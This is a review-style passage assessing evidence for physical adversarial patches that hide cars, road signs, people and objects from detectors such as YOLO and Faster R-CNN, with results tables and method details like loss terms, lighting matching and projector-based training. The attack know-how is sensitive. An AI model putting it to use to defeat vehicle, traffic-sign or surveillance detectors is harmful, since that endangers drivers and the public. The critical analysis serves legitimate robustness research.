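The researchers printed no control patch. In their digital test, a random pattern on the roof lowered objectness by 29% on the street and 51% in the car park, compared with 71% and 88% for the optimised patches. The printed patch on the white car in the car park lowered it by only 25%, less than the random pattern did digitally. The comparison is rough, but it means the white car's result is no evidence that the pattern mattered. Printed roof patches on the street lowered objectness by 66% to 80%, which is much harder to explain by the covering of the roof alone.

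Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital tests and also measured mean average precision (mAP). On the street, a random roof patch lowered mAP from 56.22% to 20.01%, and the optimised one lowered it to 5.98%. The random patch caused 36 of the 50 percentage points lost, although Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern. They credit Du and colleagues for their table of printed results, which contains the same figures as theirs, so both papers report the same physical experiment.

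The strips around the car worked better than the roof patch digitally, lowering objectness by 81% in Du and colleagues' test, but worse in print. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch stays aligned with the car as it moves, whereas a small placement error or a change of viewpoint shifts the strips relative to the car. At 15 cm per pixel, a 20 cm strip is also barely wider than one pixel, so the camera can record almost no variation across it. When Woo and Lee trained strips without the penalty on fine texture, objectness fell by only 33% even in the digital test, compared with up to 81% with the penalty.

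Both groups concluded that training patches with simulated rain, fog and snow did not help. Du and colleagues' measurements of objectness and average precision (AP) both support this. Woo and Lee's results are less clear, because patches trained with weather effects lowered objectness less than patches trained without them in every comparison, but lowered mean AP (mAP) more.

### A patch on a Jeep that had no effect

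Hartnett and colleagues fixed a 4-foot (1.2 m) square patch to the roof of a Jeep Wrangler, and a drone followed the Jeep around a desert property in California, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 m). They also laid patches on the ground along the route. In 22 videos, they found no frame in which a patch worked. In their example frames, Faster R-CNN still drew a box around the Jeep, usually labeling it as some kind of truck, and it drew no false boxes on the patch.

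The digital versions had worked, at least by mAP. A patch of 160 × 160 pixels lowered the mAP of a detector trained on COWC from 0.45 to 0.19, and that of a detector trained on drone photographs of a military vehicle in the desert from 0.71 to 0.14. Random patterns left 0.40 and 0.71. But the desert detector's average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, so the patch seems to have added false boxes more than it hid the vehicle. (Hartnett and colleagues give no confidence threshold for this recall, and more vehicles may have vanished at a normal one.)

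This fits the method Hartnett and colleagues chose, Lee and Kolter's attack, which increases detector errors of every kind. They acknowledge that such a patch makes little sense on the vehicle it is meant to hide, because false boxes on the patch would replace the real one. They put it on the roof to carry it past many backgrounds. That placement can't explain the failure, however, because the patch produced no false boxes either.

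A printing fault is also unlikely, because close-up phone photographs of the prints produced many false boxes, while a photograph of a white wall produced none. The desert itself was not the obstacle either, because a patch pasted digitally into a desert image worked. But when the Jeep was photographed by phone with several patches on it, the detector placed no boxes on the patches, so Hartnett and colleagues suspected that size and lighting were the problem.

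At the scale of the xView photographs, a 160-pixel patch spans 48 m of ground, about 40 times the width of the print. The print would fill 160 pixels of a 1,920-pixel-wide video frame only if the whole frame spanned less than 15 m of ground. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size cancelled its effect, and so did shrinking the image around it.

Such sensitivity would be expected in a patch trained without expectation over transformation (EoT). Hartnett and colleagues used EoT for only one patch, which they trained at between half and twice its normal size. That patch did no better in print, but its smallest training size was still 80 pixels, and the drone would have had to film a strip of ground less than 30 m wide for the print to appear that large. They did not train any patch for rotation or changes in brightness, although the Jeep turned, kicked up dust and reflected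 bright sunlight. The patches also failed in footage from lower altitudes, so size may not fully explain the failure.

Hartnett and colleagues had trained none of the detectors on footage of this property, so the detectors were a poor match for the scene. They consider this realistic because many users will have to use a detector trained on other images. It also means the patches had to work on scenes and viewpoints absent from their own training.

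Du and colleagues prepared for almost all of these problems. They trained on photographs of the place they attacked, with the patch at roughly the size it would have there, and randomly varied its rotation, brightness, contrast and noise. Their loss function lowered objectness directly, and they filmed at a third to half of the other study's height. They also attacked YOLOv3 instead of Faster R-CNN, but the studies differed in so many other ways that the choice of detector may not have mattered. The two results are compatible, since a roof patch can weaken detection in a place the attacker has studied but can fail completely when made without this preparation.

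Hartnett and colleagues suspect that a patch that works in a wide range of conditions would be very hard to make even with far more resources, though they call this conjecture. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded in a report for the research organisation RAND, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, that many attacks that hide objects are infeasible in practice, partly because the attacker has to know so much. Du and colleagues' attack, for example, needed the detector's weights and hundreds of photographs of the target area.

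### Cars seen from the road

At road level, the viewing angle is the main difficulty. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) describes an attack that uses screens on the car instead of paper and switches between patches according to the camera's position. The experimenters tested it on YOLOv2 over a quarter of a circle around the car. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), the detector missed the car in about 90% of video frames. The patches also worked on other car models but not on detectors with a different architecture. A printed patch can't change with the camera's position, so this result doesn't show how well paper would work.

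*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests of an attack called AdvAD, including printed patches on real vehicles. The researchers optimised one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, using photographs of pedestrians. They first photographed printouts of images that already contained the patch, which tests the effect of the printer and camera but not of a real scene. They then put printed patches on vehicles outdoors and filmed them from several viewpoints.

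The paper claims high success rates for these tests but gives only example pictures, with no counts, distances or angles. The pictures show that the patch can work on a vehicle, but not how often it does. The paper's digital results are more informative. On COCO, YOLOv5's mAP was 23.61% with the patch and 53.75% with a white one, but these figures average over all object classes, so they don't isolate cars. For tests in a driving simulator, the attackers chose trucks, whose flat sides and backs suit a rectangular patch better than a car's curved body.

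Other physical tests used model cars instead of real ones. *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024) tested a patch 2 cm square on the roof of a model car. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a success rate of 100%, but the camouflage was projected onto 3D-printed cars 18 cm long.

### Covering the whole car

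If a patch fails because the camera sees too little of it, covering more of the car should help. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, tested this by wrapping a Peugeot 307 in matt film with an adversarial pattern. Only parts such as the windows, wheels and lights remained uncovered. They took 394 photographs of the car with and without the film, from the ground and from a rooftop about two storeys up. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed the car in this share of cases:

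| Detector | Missed without film | Missed with film |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.87% | 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 4.66% | 10.50% |
| YOLO11 | 4.39% | 7.35% |
| RT-DETR | 0.00% | 2.50% |
| SSD | 14.10% | 12.70% |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.60% | 10.40% |

Even the most affected detector found the wrapped car more than four times out of five, and two detectors missed it less often than before. The two sets of photographs were taken about a week apart, so differences in weather and light could account for some of the smaller changes. Di and colleagues did not test a plain or ordinary patterned film, so the effect of the adversarial pattern itself is uncertain.

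Du and colleagues' roof sheet covered about 1 square metre, roughly an eighth of a typical car seen from above, yet it removed most of the objectness score on the street, so covered area alone is a poor predictor of success. The wrap was tested under harder conditions, because its pattern came from an attack on YOLOv3 and on a different car model, and none of the detectors in the test was YOLOv3. Measuring the effect of the extra area would require testing a small patch and a full wrap on the same car with the same detector.

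The car's uncovered parts may affect detection out of proportion to their area. Di and colleagues also took 26 drone photographs, which show mostly wrapped surface and no wheels. In their examples, detectors mislabeled the car as a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone rather than missing it. Di and colleagues do not report how often either error occurred.

Their results also cast doubt on tests with toy cars. The camouflage lowered YOLOv5's miss rate from 31.56% to 19.84% on a scale model but raised it on the real car. RT-DETR's miss rate rose by 30 percentage points on the scale model and by 2.5 on the real car.

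### Why the evidence is weaker than for signs and people

The evidence that printed patches work is weaker for cars than for stop signs or people, mainly because few experimenters have counted results on real cars. The successful overhead test involved three cars in two places, and neither that study nor the AdvAD paper reports a printed control. By contrast, Chen and colleagues filmed an unaltered stop sign beside each printed one, and in tests on people, Wu and colleagues photographed white and upside-down posters as well as optimised ones.

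None of the tests of printed patches on full-size cars separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of the paper. Cao and colleagues did so in a simple test with one pedestrian. They filmed the person from a car moving at about 7 km/h, once with a blank sheet of A4 paper on the chest and once with their patch. The detector gave the person a score above 0.9 with the blank sheet but missed the person with the patch.

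Printed patches are harder to test on cars than on people, partly because of cost. Du and colleagues could not test every combination of car, light and movement because they needed approval from the aviation authorities and enough staff. Di and colleagues cite the price of wrapping a whole vehicle. A poster or T-shirt is much cheaper to reprint and test on another person.

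## Printed and displayed patches away from the object

In digital tests, a patch in one corner of a photograph can make a detector miss objects elsewhere in it. A printed patch has to work even after the printer and camera have altered its colours and blurred its details. Few experimenters have counted how often printed patches succeed.

### A sheet of paper in front of a webcam

Lee and Kolter printed their patch on ordinary printer paper and filmed it in natural light with a standard webcam while YOLOv3 processed the video in real time. YOLOv3 stopped detecting objects that the patch did not touch, even moving ones, as long as the patch stayed still. Lee and Kolter believed this was the first printed patch to hide objects from a detector without overlapping them.

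The effect weakened with distance, so a patch at the side of the picture had to be larger to hide objects far from it. It could not hide objects that YOLOv3 had detected with enough confidence. At the usual real-time threshold of 0.5, hiding an object with a score of 0.55 takes a drop of only 0.06, while hiding one with a score of 0.95 takes a drop of 0.46. A demonstration with weakly detected objects can therefore make the patch look much more effective than it is. Lee and Kolter give no success rates or distances for the webcam test, and no results for a plain sheet of paper.

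Pavlitskaya and colleagues also printed their patches, which they had trained with varying positions but not varying sizes or lighting. The printed patches hid no objects, because no object's confidence fell below the 0.5 threshold. They then trained new patches with random changes in hue, brightness, saturation and contrast, rotations of up to 15 degrees, and sizes from 60 to 120 pixels. The average success rate was 35.8% for patches trained in a gradually widening area and 56.1% for patches trained at random positions.

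These two figures probably come from digital images, although they appear under the heading "Experiments in the Real World". Pavlitskaya and colleagues describe five runs on 10,000 COCO photographs and mention no camera, scene or number of frames. Their success rate also compares two versions of an image that differ only in the patch, which is much easier to do with stored photographs than with a camera. Apart from the heading, the only evidence for a camera test is that they call the rates much lower than "in the digital setting". That phrase may just refer to their earlier patches, which did not have to withstand changes of light and size.

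If the figures are digital, the paper's only printed result is the failure. The lower rates would then come from making the patches more robust, since both training methods had reached about 70% in the earlier digital tests. The gap between the two methods also grew from about 4 points to 20.

### One indoor scene under changing conditions

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested a patch like Lee and Kolter's more systematically at Graz University of Technology. Their scene contained a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They printed a "global" patch, optimised against YOLOv3 to work anywhere in the scene, and a "local" patch, optimised against YOLOv5 to hide an object that it partly overlaps. They give the sizes of both but discuss results only for the global patch, so the study does not show which kind is less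 affected by changes in light or angle.

They changed one condition at a time and then imitated the same change digitally:

| Condition | Printed global patch | Digital global patch |
|---|---|---|
| Size | larger patches hid more | same trend, stronger effect |
| Rotation in the plane of the picture | failed beyond about 20° | same limit, stronger effect |
| Tilt away from the camera | worked up to about 40° | same limit, stronger effect |
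| Brightness | failed in overexposed images, worked in dim light | worked at every brightness |
| Hue of the light | failed between 200° and 300° (blue to magenta) | slightly disturbed between 150° and 200° |

The patch probably tolerates tilting better than rotation in the image plane because a 40-degree tilt makes the sheet look only about a quarter narrower, while rotation changes the direction of every edge in the pattern. Lee and Kolter trained their patch for in-plane rotations of only 10 degrees, so a limit of 20 degrees is unsurprising.

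The largest difference between print and simulation came from coloured light. In one comparison, YOLOv3's mean average precision (mAP) with the patch was 0.40 under a coloured lamp but 0.14 when software changed the hue. The scene had only about six objects, so if each counts equally, the difference amounts to one or two objects.

Schack and colleagues found that the printed patch worked better on the side of the scene closer to its target. To measure the effect of distance, they pasted the patch digitally at many positions around the tennis racket. It stopped working when the gap between the patch and the racket's box reached about 400 pixels, less than a third of the width of a 1,280-pixel webcam image. The range may be longer for other objects, because the racket was hard to hide and often needed a larger or closer patch. They suggest the racket was hard to hide because the patch's training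 set, COCO, has only about 5,000 tennis rackets, compared with 25,000 bottles and over 250,000 people.

### Beside an aircraft or all around it

Tests with model aircraft directly compare a printed patch beside an object with a pattern that surrounds it. In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) placed prints on, beside or around 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale and ran 20 detectors trained on aerial photographs. Their own pattern, the contextual background attack (CBA), fills a square around the aircraft but leaves the aircraft uncovered. In training, a mask keeps the aircraft's pixels unchanged, and the optimiser changes only the surrounding pixels to lower the average objectness score.

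The table gives the average confidence for the 18 aircraft, with each pattern tested on the detector it was optimised against. Scores below 0.2 count as zero, so an average of 0.000 means the detector found none of the aircraft. APPA is an earlier attack by members of the same group.

| Detector | No patch | 2019 method, on the aircraft | APPA, on the aircraft | APPA, beside it | CBA, around it |
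|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.996 | 0.179 | 0.246 | 0.929 | 0.000 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.752 | 0.503 | 0.968 | 0.264 |
| YOLOv2 | 0.862 | 0.096 | 0.038 | 0.771 | 0.000 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.897 | 0.805 | 0.851 | 0.774 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.816 | 0.746 | 0.704 | 0.764 | 0.000 |

A printed patch beside the aircraft lowered the average confidence by only 0.03 to 0.12. In the digital test, the same kind of patch had left YOLOv2 with 21% of its average precision (AP) and Faster R-CNN with 30%. With the printed patch, YOLOv2 kept 89% of its confidence and Faster R-CNN kept 97%. AP and confidence are different measures, but the gap is so wide that the patch must have lost most of its effect when it was printed and photographed. By contrast, the APPA patch on the aircraft worked against YOLOv2 in both the digital and printed tests.

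The pattern around the aircraft did far better, hiding all 18 models from ten of the detectors. Lian and colleagues chose this arrangement because earlier attacks had worked better when the patch was larger and closer to the object. To check whether size and position alone could explain the result, they placed APPA patterns of the same size in the same position, and these hardly affected the detector. The pattern itself therefore matters, although they show this check in example pictures without reporting counts. The aircraft also stayed hidden when they varied the lighting and viewing angle.

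As in Wu and colleagues' tests on people, the pattern trained on Faster R-CNN was not the strongest against that detector. Faster R-CNN's average confidence was 0.264 with this pattern, 0.128 with one trained on YOLOv5n, and 0.000 with one trained on SSD. The pattern trained on YOLOv2 transferred poorly, leaving an average confidence of 0.677.

A shorter paper, *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), appears to report the same experiment on four detectors. The scores under attack match, but YOLOv5's score without a patch is 0.904 instead of 0.816. This doesn't affect the conclusion, since the score with the pattern is zero in both papers.

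The scale of the models matters more. A 40 m airliner becomes a 10 cm model, and a square with 10 cm sides fits on a sheet of printer paper. At full size, the square would cover 1,600 square metres of ground, and the aircraft would have to park in the middle of it. The test shows that such a pattern still works after being printed and photographed at close range, but not that it would work in images taken from a real aircraft or satellite.

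### Screens as backgrounds

*Attack Anything* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2024) replaces the entire background of an image with an adversarial pattern and leaves every object untouched. In a physical test, the researchers displayed the pattern on an LED screen around real objects, and they report that it hid the objects from YOLOv5 at a confidence threshold of 0.25. They suspect that some earlier background attacks succeeded partly because the images were unlike those the detector was trained on. An unusual background might hide an object even without being optimised, so they show results for random noise in digital images as a control.

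*Adversarial Background* (Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues, 2025), a conference poster, also applies a texture to the whole scene. In simulation, the texture lowered YOLOv5s's recall for people by 43 percentage points, and by 35 points with the ObjectSeeker defence active. In physical tests with a 70-inch monitor, it prevented detection in 70% of video frames.

The 70% figure would be stronger evidence if real people stood in front of the monitor than if the monitor displayed the people too. In the second case, the camera would be filming a finished digital attack, so the test would show only that the texture still works after being displayed and filmed. It would not test whether the texture works behind a real person, despite the person's shadow, changes of focus and differences in brightness between the screen and the room. The 70% also has to be compared with the share of frames in which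 YOLOv5s misses people against an ordinary background.

### A film on the camera lens

Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, put the pattern on the camera. They printed eight blurry coloured ovals on a transparent film of about 15 × 8 mm and attached it to the lens. The film is meant to hide every stop sign while the detector continues to find cars, people and other objects. Each pixel of the resulting image is a mixture:

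pixel = (1 − α) · scene + α · colour of the film

where α is the opacity of the film at that point, at most 0.4 in the main tests. A film so close to the lens can't show fine detail, so the optimiser changes only the position, radius, slant and colour of each oval. That makes 8 numbers per oval and 64 in total, compared with the 112,500 in Wu and colleagues' patch.

The loss to be minimised has four terms. The first is the product of the objectness score and the stop-sign score, and the second is the overlap between the predicted box and the sign. The third penalises any change in the scores of other classes, and the fourth is the non-printability score. In preliminary tests, lowering only the objectness score or only the class score did not work well enough.

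Zolfi and colleagues tested the film with a webcam that filmed driving videos on a 21-inch screen. They counted an object as missed if YOLOv5 had found it without a film but gave it a score below 0.4 with one:

| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised ovals | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random ovals | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

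Random ovals caused almost half as many missed stop signs as the optimised ones, so much of the effect comes from having any coloured spots on the lens. As designed, optimisation added about 22 points for stop signs but only 2 for other objects. In most scenes, the detector eventually found the sign, but so late that a driving system would have had little time to react.

The ovals also transferred to other detectors in the digital test. Optimised against YOLOv5, they reduced Faster R-CNN's AP for stop signs from 94.31% to 54.53% and YOLOv2's from 81.54% to 57.36%. The paper compares its physical miss rate of 42.27% with a fall of 42.47 points in YOLOv5's AP, but these are different measures, so the close match does not show that the film is as effective in print as in the digital test.

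An attacker has to touch the camera to apply the film, perhaps before the camera is sold. The film then affects only that camera, but does so wherever the camera goes. A poster needs only a place within the camera's view and can affect every camera that passes. Because the film stays in the same place in the image and never shrinks with distance, it avoids two of the main problems of a printed patch.

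The film never touches the stop sign, but one of its coloured ovals can still overlap the sign in the image. Zolfi and colleagues' result is therefore not evidence that a patch elsewhere in the scene can hide a sign through the detector's receptive field.

### The area each method needs

An on-object patch keeps the same proportion to its target at any distance, because both shrink together in the image. The off-object patches had to fill a considerable part of the picture:

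| Method | Size of the print or display | Part of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues, on a person | 40 × 40 cm | about 0.3% if the person is 100 pixels tall in a 416-pixel square image |
| Lee and Kolter | ordinary printer paper | 4% to 8% in training |
| Schack and colleagues, global patch | a quarter of the picture's width | about 11% of a widescreen image |
| Lian and colleagues, around model aircraft | a square about as large as the aircraft | the area directly around the target |
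| Onoda and colleagues | 70-inch monitor, about 155 × 87 cm | a texture over the whole scene |
| Zolfi and colleagues | 15 × 8 mm film | ovals over at most about a fifth |

The percentage for Thys and colleagues assumes a person 1.7 m tall, and the percentage for the film uses the ovals' largest possible radius and ignores their slant.

The Graz study reports sizes for local and global patches in the same scene. A 7 × 7 cm local patch clearly lowered the detector's confidence for most objects, but the tennis racket needed an 11 × 11 cm patch. If the camera's view was 1 m wide at the patch, the global patch measured 25 × 25 cm, about thirteen times the area of the 7 × 7 cm patch. The comparison is rough because the two patches attack different detectors and the global one is meant to hide every object at once.

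An attacker might not always need so large an area. *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers* (Lin, 2024) reports high performance in physical tests with an inconspicuous pattern outside the object's box. But a patch that has to fill a quarter of the picture's width must get much larger as its distance from the camera increases. With a lens that covers 60 degrees, an A4 sheet is wide enough only within about 70 cm of the camera. At 10 m, the patch would have to be 2.9 m wide, with about fifty times the area of the square that Thys and colleagues held in front of a person.

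## Why printed patches do worse than digital ones

Most patches lose much of their effect when printed. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, which introduces a method called PAPLA, measured this loss with one camera and five objects: a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. The experimenters optimised patches against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, then either pasted them digitally into the camera's image or printed them as stickers on a $35,000 press. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with a sticker, so printing removed about three quarters of the patches' effect.

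A printed patch could do worse than a digital one because of its printed colours, the lighting, blur and pixelation, file compression, the viewing angle, the edges of the patch, or its position. Few experiments change only one of these factors.

### Paper dolls

Wu and colleagues tried to narrow down the causes using "paper dolls". They printed 20 COCO photographs and a set of patches separately, laid the patches on the printed people and photographed the result. A doll has no real body or surroundings, so if those caused most of the loss, the patches should have worked almost as well on dolls as in digital images. Against YOLOv2, the patches did only slightly better on dolls than on full-size posters. Wu and colleagues concluded that the imaging process (the camera's processing, pixelation and compression) matters most.

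The experiment rules out fewer causes than this suggests. The patches on the dolls were also printed, so wrong colours could explain the loss, although Wu and colleagues considered the printouts faithful. The posters were flat, like the dolls, so comparing the two tells us little about cloth. With 20 dolls per patch, one extra success raises the rate by 5 percentage points.

### Colour and light

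No experiment here isolates the effect of printed colours on detection. PAPLA compared photographs of three stickers, taken with three cameras, with the digital versions and found that 99.34% of pixels differed. But this figure includes any difference, however small. Between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, 78.26% of pixels differed, a difference that printing cannot explain.

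*DOEPatch* (2023) compared the hue distributions of three digital patches with those of the same patches printed on T-shirts and found a similarity of 0.82 to 0.83. The paper credits the non-printability score with greatly reducing the colour loss. However, the comparison leaves out brightness and the position of each colour, both of which matter to a detector. Woo and Lee kept the weight of the non-printability score fixed, so their experiments don't show how much the score helps either.

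The evidence on lighting is stronger. In *REAP* (2023), Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues rendered patches onto photographs of road signs and adjusted each patch's brightness and contrast to match the sign. Without this adjustment, the attack success rate rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF, a one-stage detector outside the YOLO series, and by 14 on Faster R-CNN. A patch pasted at full brightness onto a shaded sign has far more contrast than a real print would. Simplifying the geometry had a smaller effect.

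Adjusting the whole picture uniformly may not be enough to imitate real light. Schack and colleagues trained a small neural network to find the changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation that best reproduced the effect of a coloured lamp. The patch still worked much better in the adjusted picture than under the lamp. They point out that materials reflect light differently, and a uniform adjustment can't reproduce those differences. But the network had only 23 training photographs, so part of the gap may be because the adjustment matched the lamp's effect poorly.

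### Blur, pixelation and compression

Schack and colleagues tested the effect of blur alone by digitally filtering fine detail out of the picture. Under strong filtering, a simulated printed patch had no effect on YOLOv3's accuracy, and it began to lower accuracy only when enough detail remained. Reducing the number of colours in the picture did little to weaken the patch. The test used a single indoor scene.

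Pixelation depends on how large the patch appears. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) compared rotation, scale and location in digital tests and found that scale had a significant effect on success. Suppose a camera with a 60-degree lens films a 40 cm patch from 10 metres away. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide, the patch is about 67 pixels wide. If the detector shrinks the picture to a width of 416 pixels, the patch shrinks to about 14. A digital test includes most of this loss of detail if it pastes the patch at 14 pixels, but not if it uses only large, nearby objects.

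Wu and colleagues, Schack and colleagues and the PAPLA experimenters did not test compression separately, though a simple way to do so would be to save the same photographs at several levels of compression. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) provides evidence that other steps inside a camera can matter. It describes attacks on image classifiers that work through one camera's image processing or lens but not through another's, even when both cameras feed the same classifier. The targeted success rate exceeded 90%. These attacks were designed to be specific to one camera, so they don't show how much effectiveness an ordinary patch loses from one camera to the next.

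### Viewing angle, edges and position

In an appendix, Schack and colleagues report how tilting a printed patch on an object affected YOLOv5. The table gives the average confidence for four objects, with the patch tilted about one axis:

| Object | No patch | −60° | −30° | 0° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person (a picture) | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Cup | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
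| Bottle | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Tennis racket | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

At 60 degrees, the patch lost most of its effect in nearly every case. But a steep angle also weakens a digital patch if the software draws it correctly. Schack and colleagues' patch for hiding objects elsewhere in the scene failed at about the same angles in print as in digital tests. Angle therefore makes printed patches look worse than digital ones mainly when the digital test leaves out steep views or draws them badly.

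*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) found that digital tests can overestimate a printed patch's success when they paste a flat patch into a picture. It instead builds a three-dimensional model of a real place from many photographs, attaches the patch to an object in the model, and renders it from new positions. Across seven places, its overall success rates agreed with photographs of the printed patch to 99.30%, compared with 93.54% for flat pasting. In close views from the side, flat pasting could predict high success where the printed patch almost never worked. The pasted patch can still face the camera when a real one would look narrow or be partly out of sight.

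Wu and colleagues suggest that digital attacks benefit from the artefacts that software leaves around the edges of a pasted patch. They can't test this separately with their dolls, because a paper patch lacks those artefacts and also has to pass through a printer and camera. A better test would compare a doll with a printed photograph that already contains the digital patch. Both would go through the same printer and camera, but only the photograph would keep the artefacts.

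Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested the effect of position digitally and found that shifting their patch by one pixel made it fail in most cases. The overhead tests on cars offer indirect evidence that position also matters in print. On the street, the roof patch worked about as well in print as digitally, while the strips around the car lost much of their effect. Woo and Lee describe the same coated paper for both arrangements, so a general printing fault is unlikely to explain why only the strips got worse. The strips' narrow width and less certain alignment are more likely causes.

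### Patches on 14,651 real road signs

Hingun and colleagues built REAP to test patches on many real scenes without printing each one. It contains 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs. For each sign, a program traces the outline, fits a polygon or ellipse to it, and finds reference points for matching the patch's perspective to the sign's. Triangular signs have only three usable corners, so they get a simpler transformation. The researchers checked the annotations by hand.

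The lighting match changes each patch pixel P to

P′ = αP + β

where β is the 20th percentile of the real sign's pixel values and α is the difference between its 80th and 20th percentiles. If these percentiles are 0.5 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, then α is 0.4 and β is 0.1. A white pixel in the patch becomes 0.5 and a black one 0.1, so the patch keeps only 40% of its contrast. Both steps have gradients, so an attacker can optimise a patch through them.

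To check the rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a real patch, then rendered the patch onto the clean photographs. The full perspective transformation placed the corners with an error of 1.13, compared with 1.72 for simple shifting and scaling. The test compares corner positions and pixel values, so it does not establish that a detector misses the same signs with the rendered patch as with the real one.

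The attacker in the main experiment has the detector's weights and makes one patch for each of 100 sign classes, using five photographs per class. The detectors are Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO, which is based on a transformer. The table gives the share of signs that each detector missed or assigned to the wrong class. The last three columns are for detectors with adversarial training, which means that their training images included patches optimised against them:

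| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO | Faster R-CNN, adv. trained | YOLOF, adv. trained | DINO, adv. trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% | 3.1% | 21.0% | 9.4% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% | 3.8% | 22.5% | 1.8% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% | 6.1% | 27.1% | 1.2% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% | 13.9% | 57.7% | 3.6% |

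Hingun and colleagues conclude that existing attacks fail on most images. This is true of the two smaller patch sizes, but with the largest patches the ordinary detectors failed on half to almost three quarters of the signs. They note that the largest patches are easy to see and close in size to those used in earlier stop-sign attacks. The failures also include wrong labels, so fewer signs vanished than the table might suggest.

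The attacker may have been weaker than it could have been. A second version, REAP-S, groups the signs into 11 classes by shape and size and gave the attacker 50 photographs per class. The smallest patch then raised Faster R-CNN's error rate by 30 points, compared with 11 in the main version, though the change of classes may also have contributed. Adding random colour changes or noise while training the patch made almost no difference.

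REAP-S also allows a comparison with a simpler synthetic test, in which Hingun and colleagues pasted a standard picture of each sign at random positions on background photographs. They trained a separate set of patches for this test. The table gives attack success rates among signs that the detector had found without a patch:

| Patch | Faster R-CNN, synthetic | Faster R-CNN, REAP-S | YOLOF, synthetic | YOLOF, REAP-S | DINO, synthetic | DINO, REAP-S |
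|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73.1% | 39.2% | 88.6% | 38.9% | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88.3% | 56.1% | 91.1% | 52.8% | 72.6% | 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6% | 82.0% | 100.0% | 86.1% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The synthetic test gave higher attack success rates than real photographs throughout, and the sign classes that were easiest to attack in it were not reliably the easiest in the photographs. Subtracting a fixed amount from synthetic results therefore cannot correct them.

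Adversarial training almost cancelled the effect of the smallest patch on Faster R-CNN and YOLOF, but YOLOF still failed on 57.7% of signs with the largest patch. DINO made fewer errors with patches than without them. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to some of the patches. It may have learned to treat a patch as a clue that a sign is present.

The REAP paper also tested stronger attacks on the adversarially trained detectors, including one that made a new 10 × 10 inch patch for every sign in REAP-S. These per-sign patches raised the success rate to 16.0% on Faster R-CNN, 28.2% on YOLOF and 2.7% on DINO. The paper describes the detectors' robustness as a tentative conclusion that needs more research. It estimates that adversarial training lowers mean average precision (mAP) on clean images by about 5 points, although the main REAP results show no such loss.

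### Learning a patch through a projector

PAPLA trains the patch in the physical scene, without printing or simulation. A projector casts the current patch onto the object, a camera photographs the scene, and the program uses the photograph to update the patch. This repeats until the detector's confidence is low enough or a set number of rounds is reached. The patch therefore adapts to the actual surface, lighting and camera.

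In the published version of *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, printed DPatches left YOLOv3 with an average confidence of 0.96 to 1.00 for a stop sign, a model car, a plant and a cup. Projected patches lowered it to between 0 and 0.04. The averages are over ten runs viewed through one lens.

The experimenters attribute the improvement to avoiding the colour errors and noise of the usual method, or including them in the training. Their results for an attack with natural-looking patches suggest that there is more to it. The table gives average confidence for the potted plant:

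| Detector | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch | Projected patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| RetinaNet | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| SSD | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

The projected patch did far better than the digital results, such as 0.81 on Faster R-CNN. If colour errors and noise were the only problem with physical patches, removing them should only have brought performance back to roughly the digital level. A projector also adds light to the object and its surroundings, and across the experiments the projected patches changed the picture more than the digital ones did. The experimenters did not project a plain or random image as a control. They also did not project a digitally trained patch, which would have separated the benefit of physical training from the effect of the projector.

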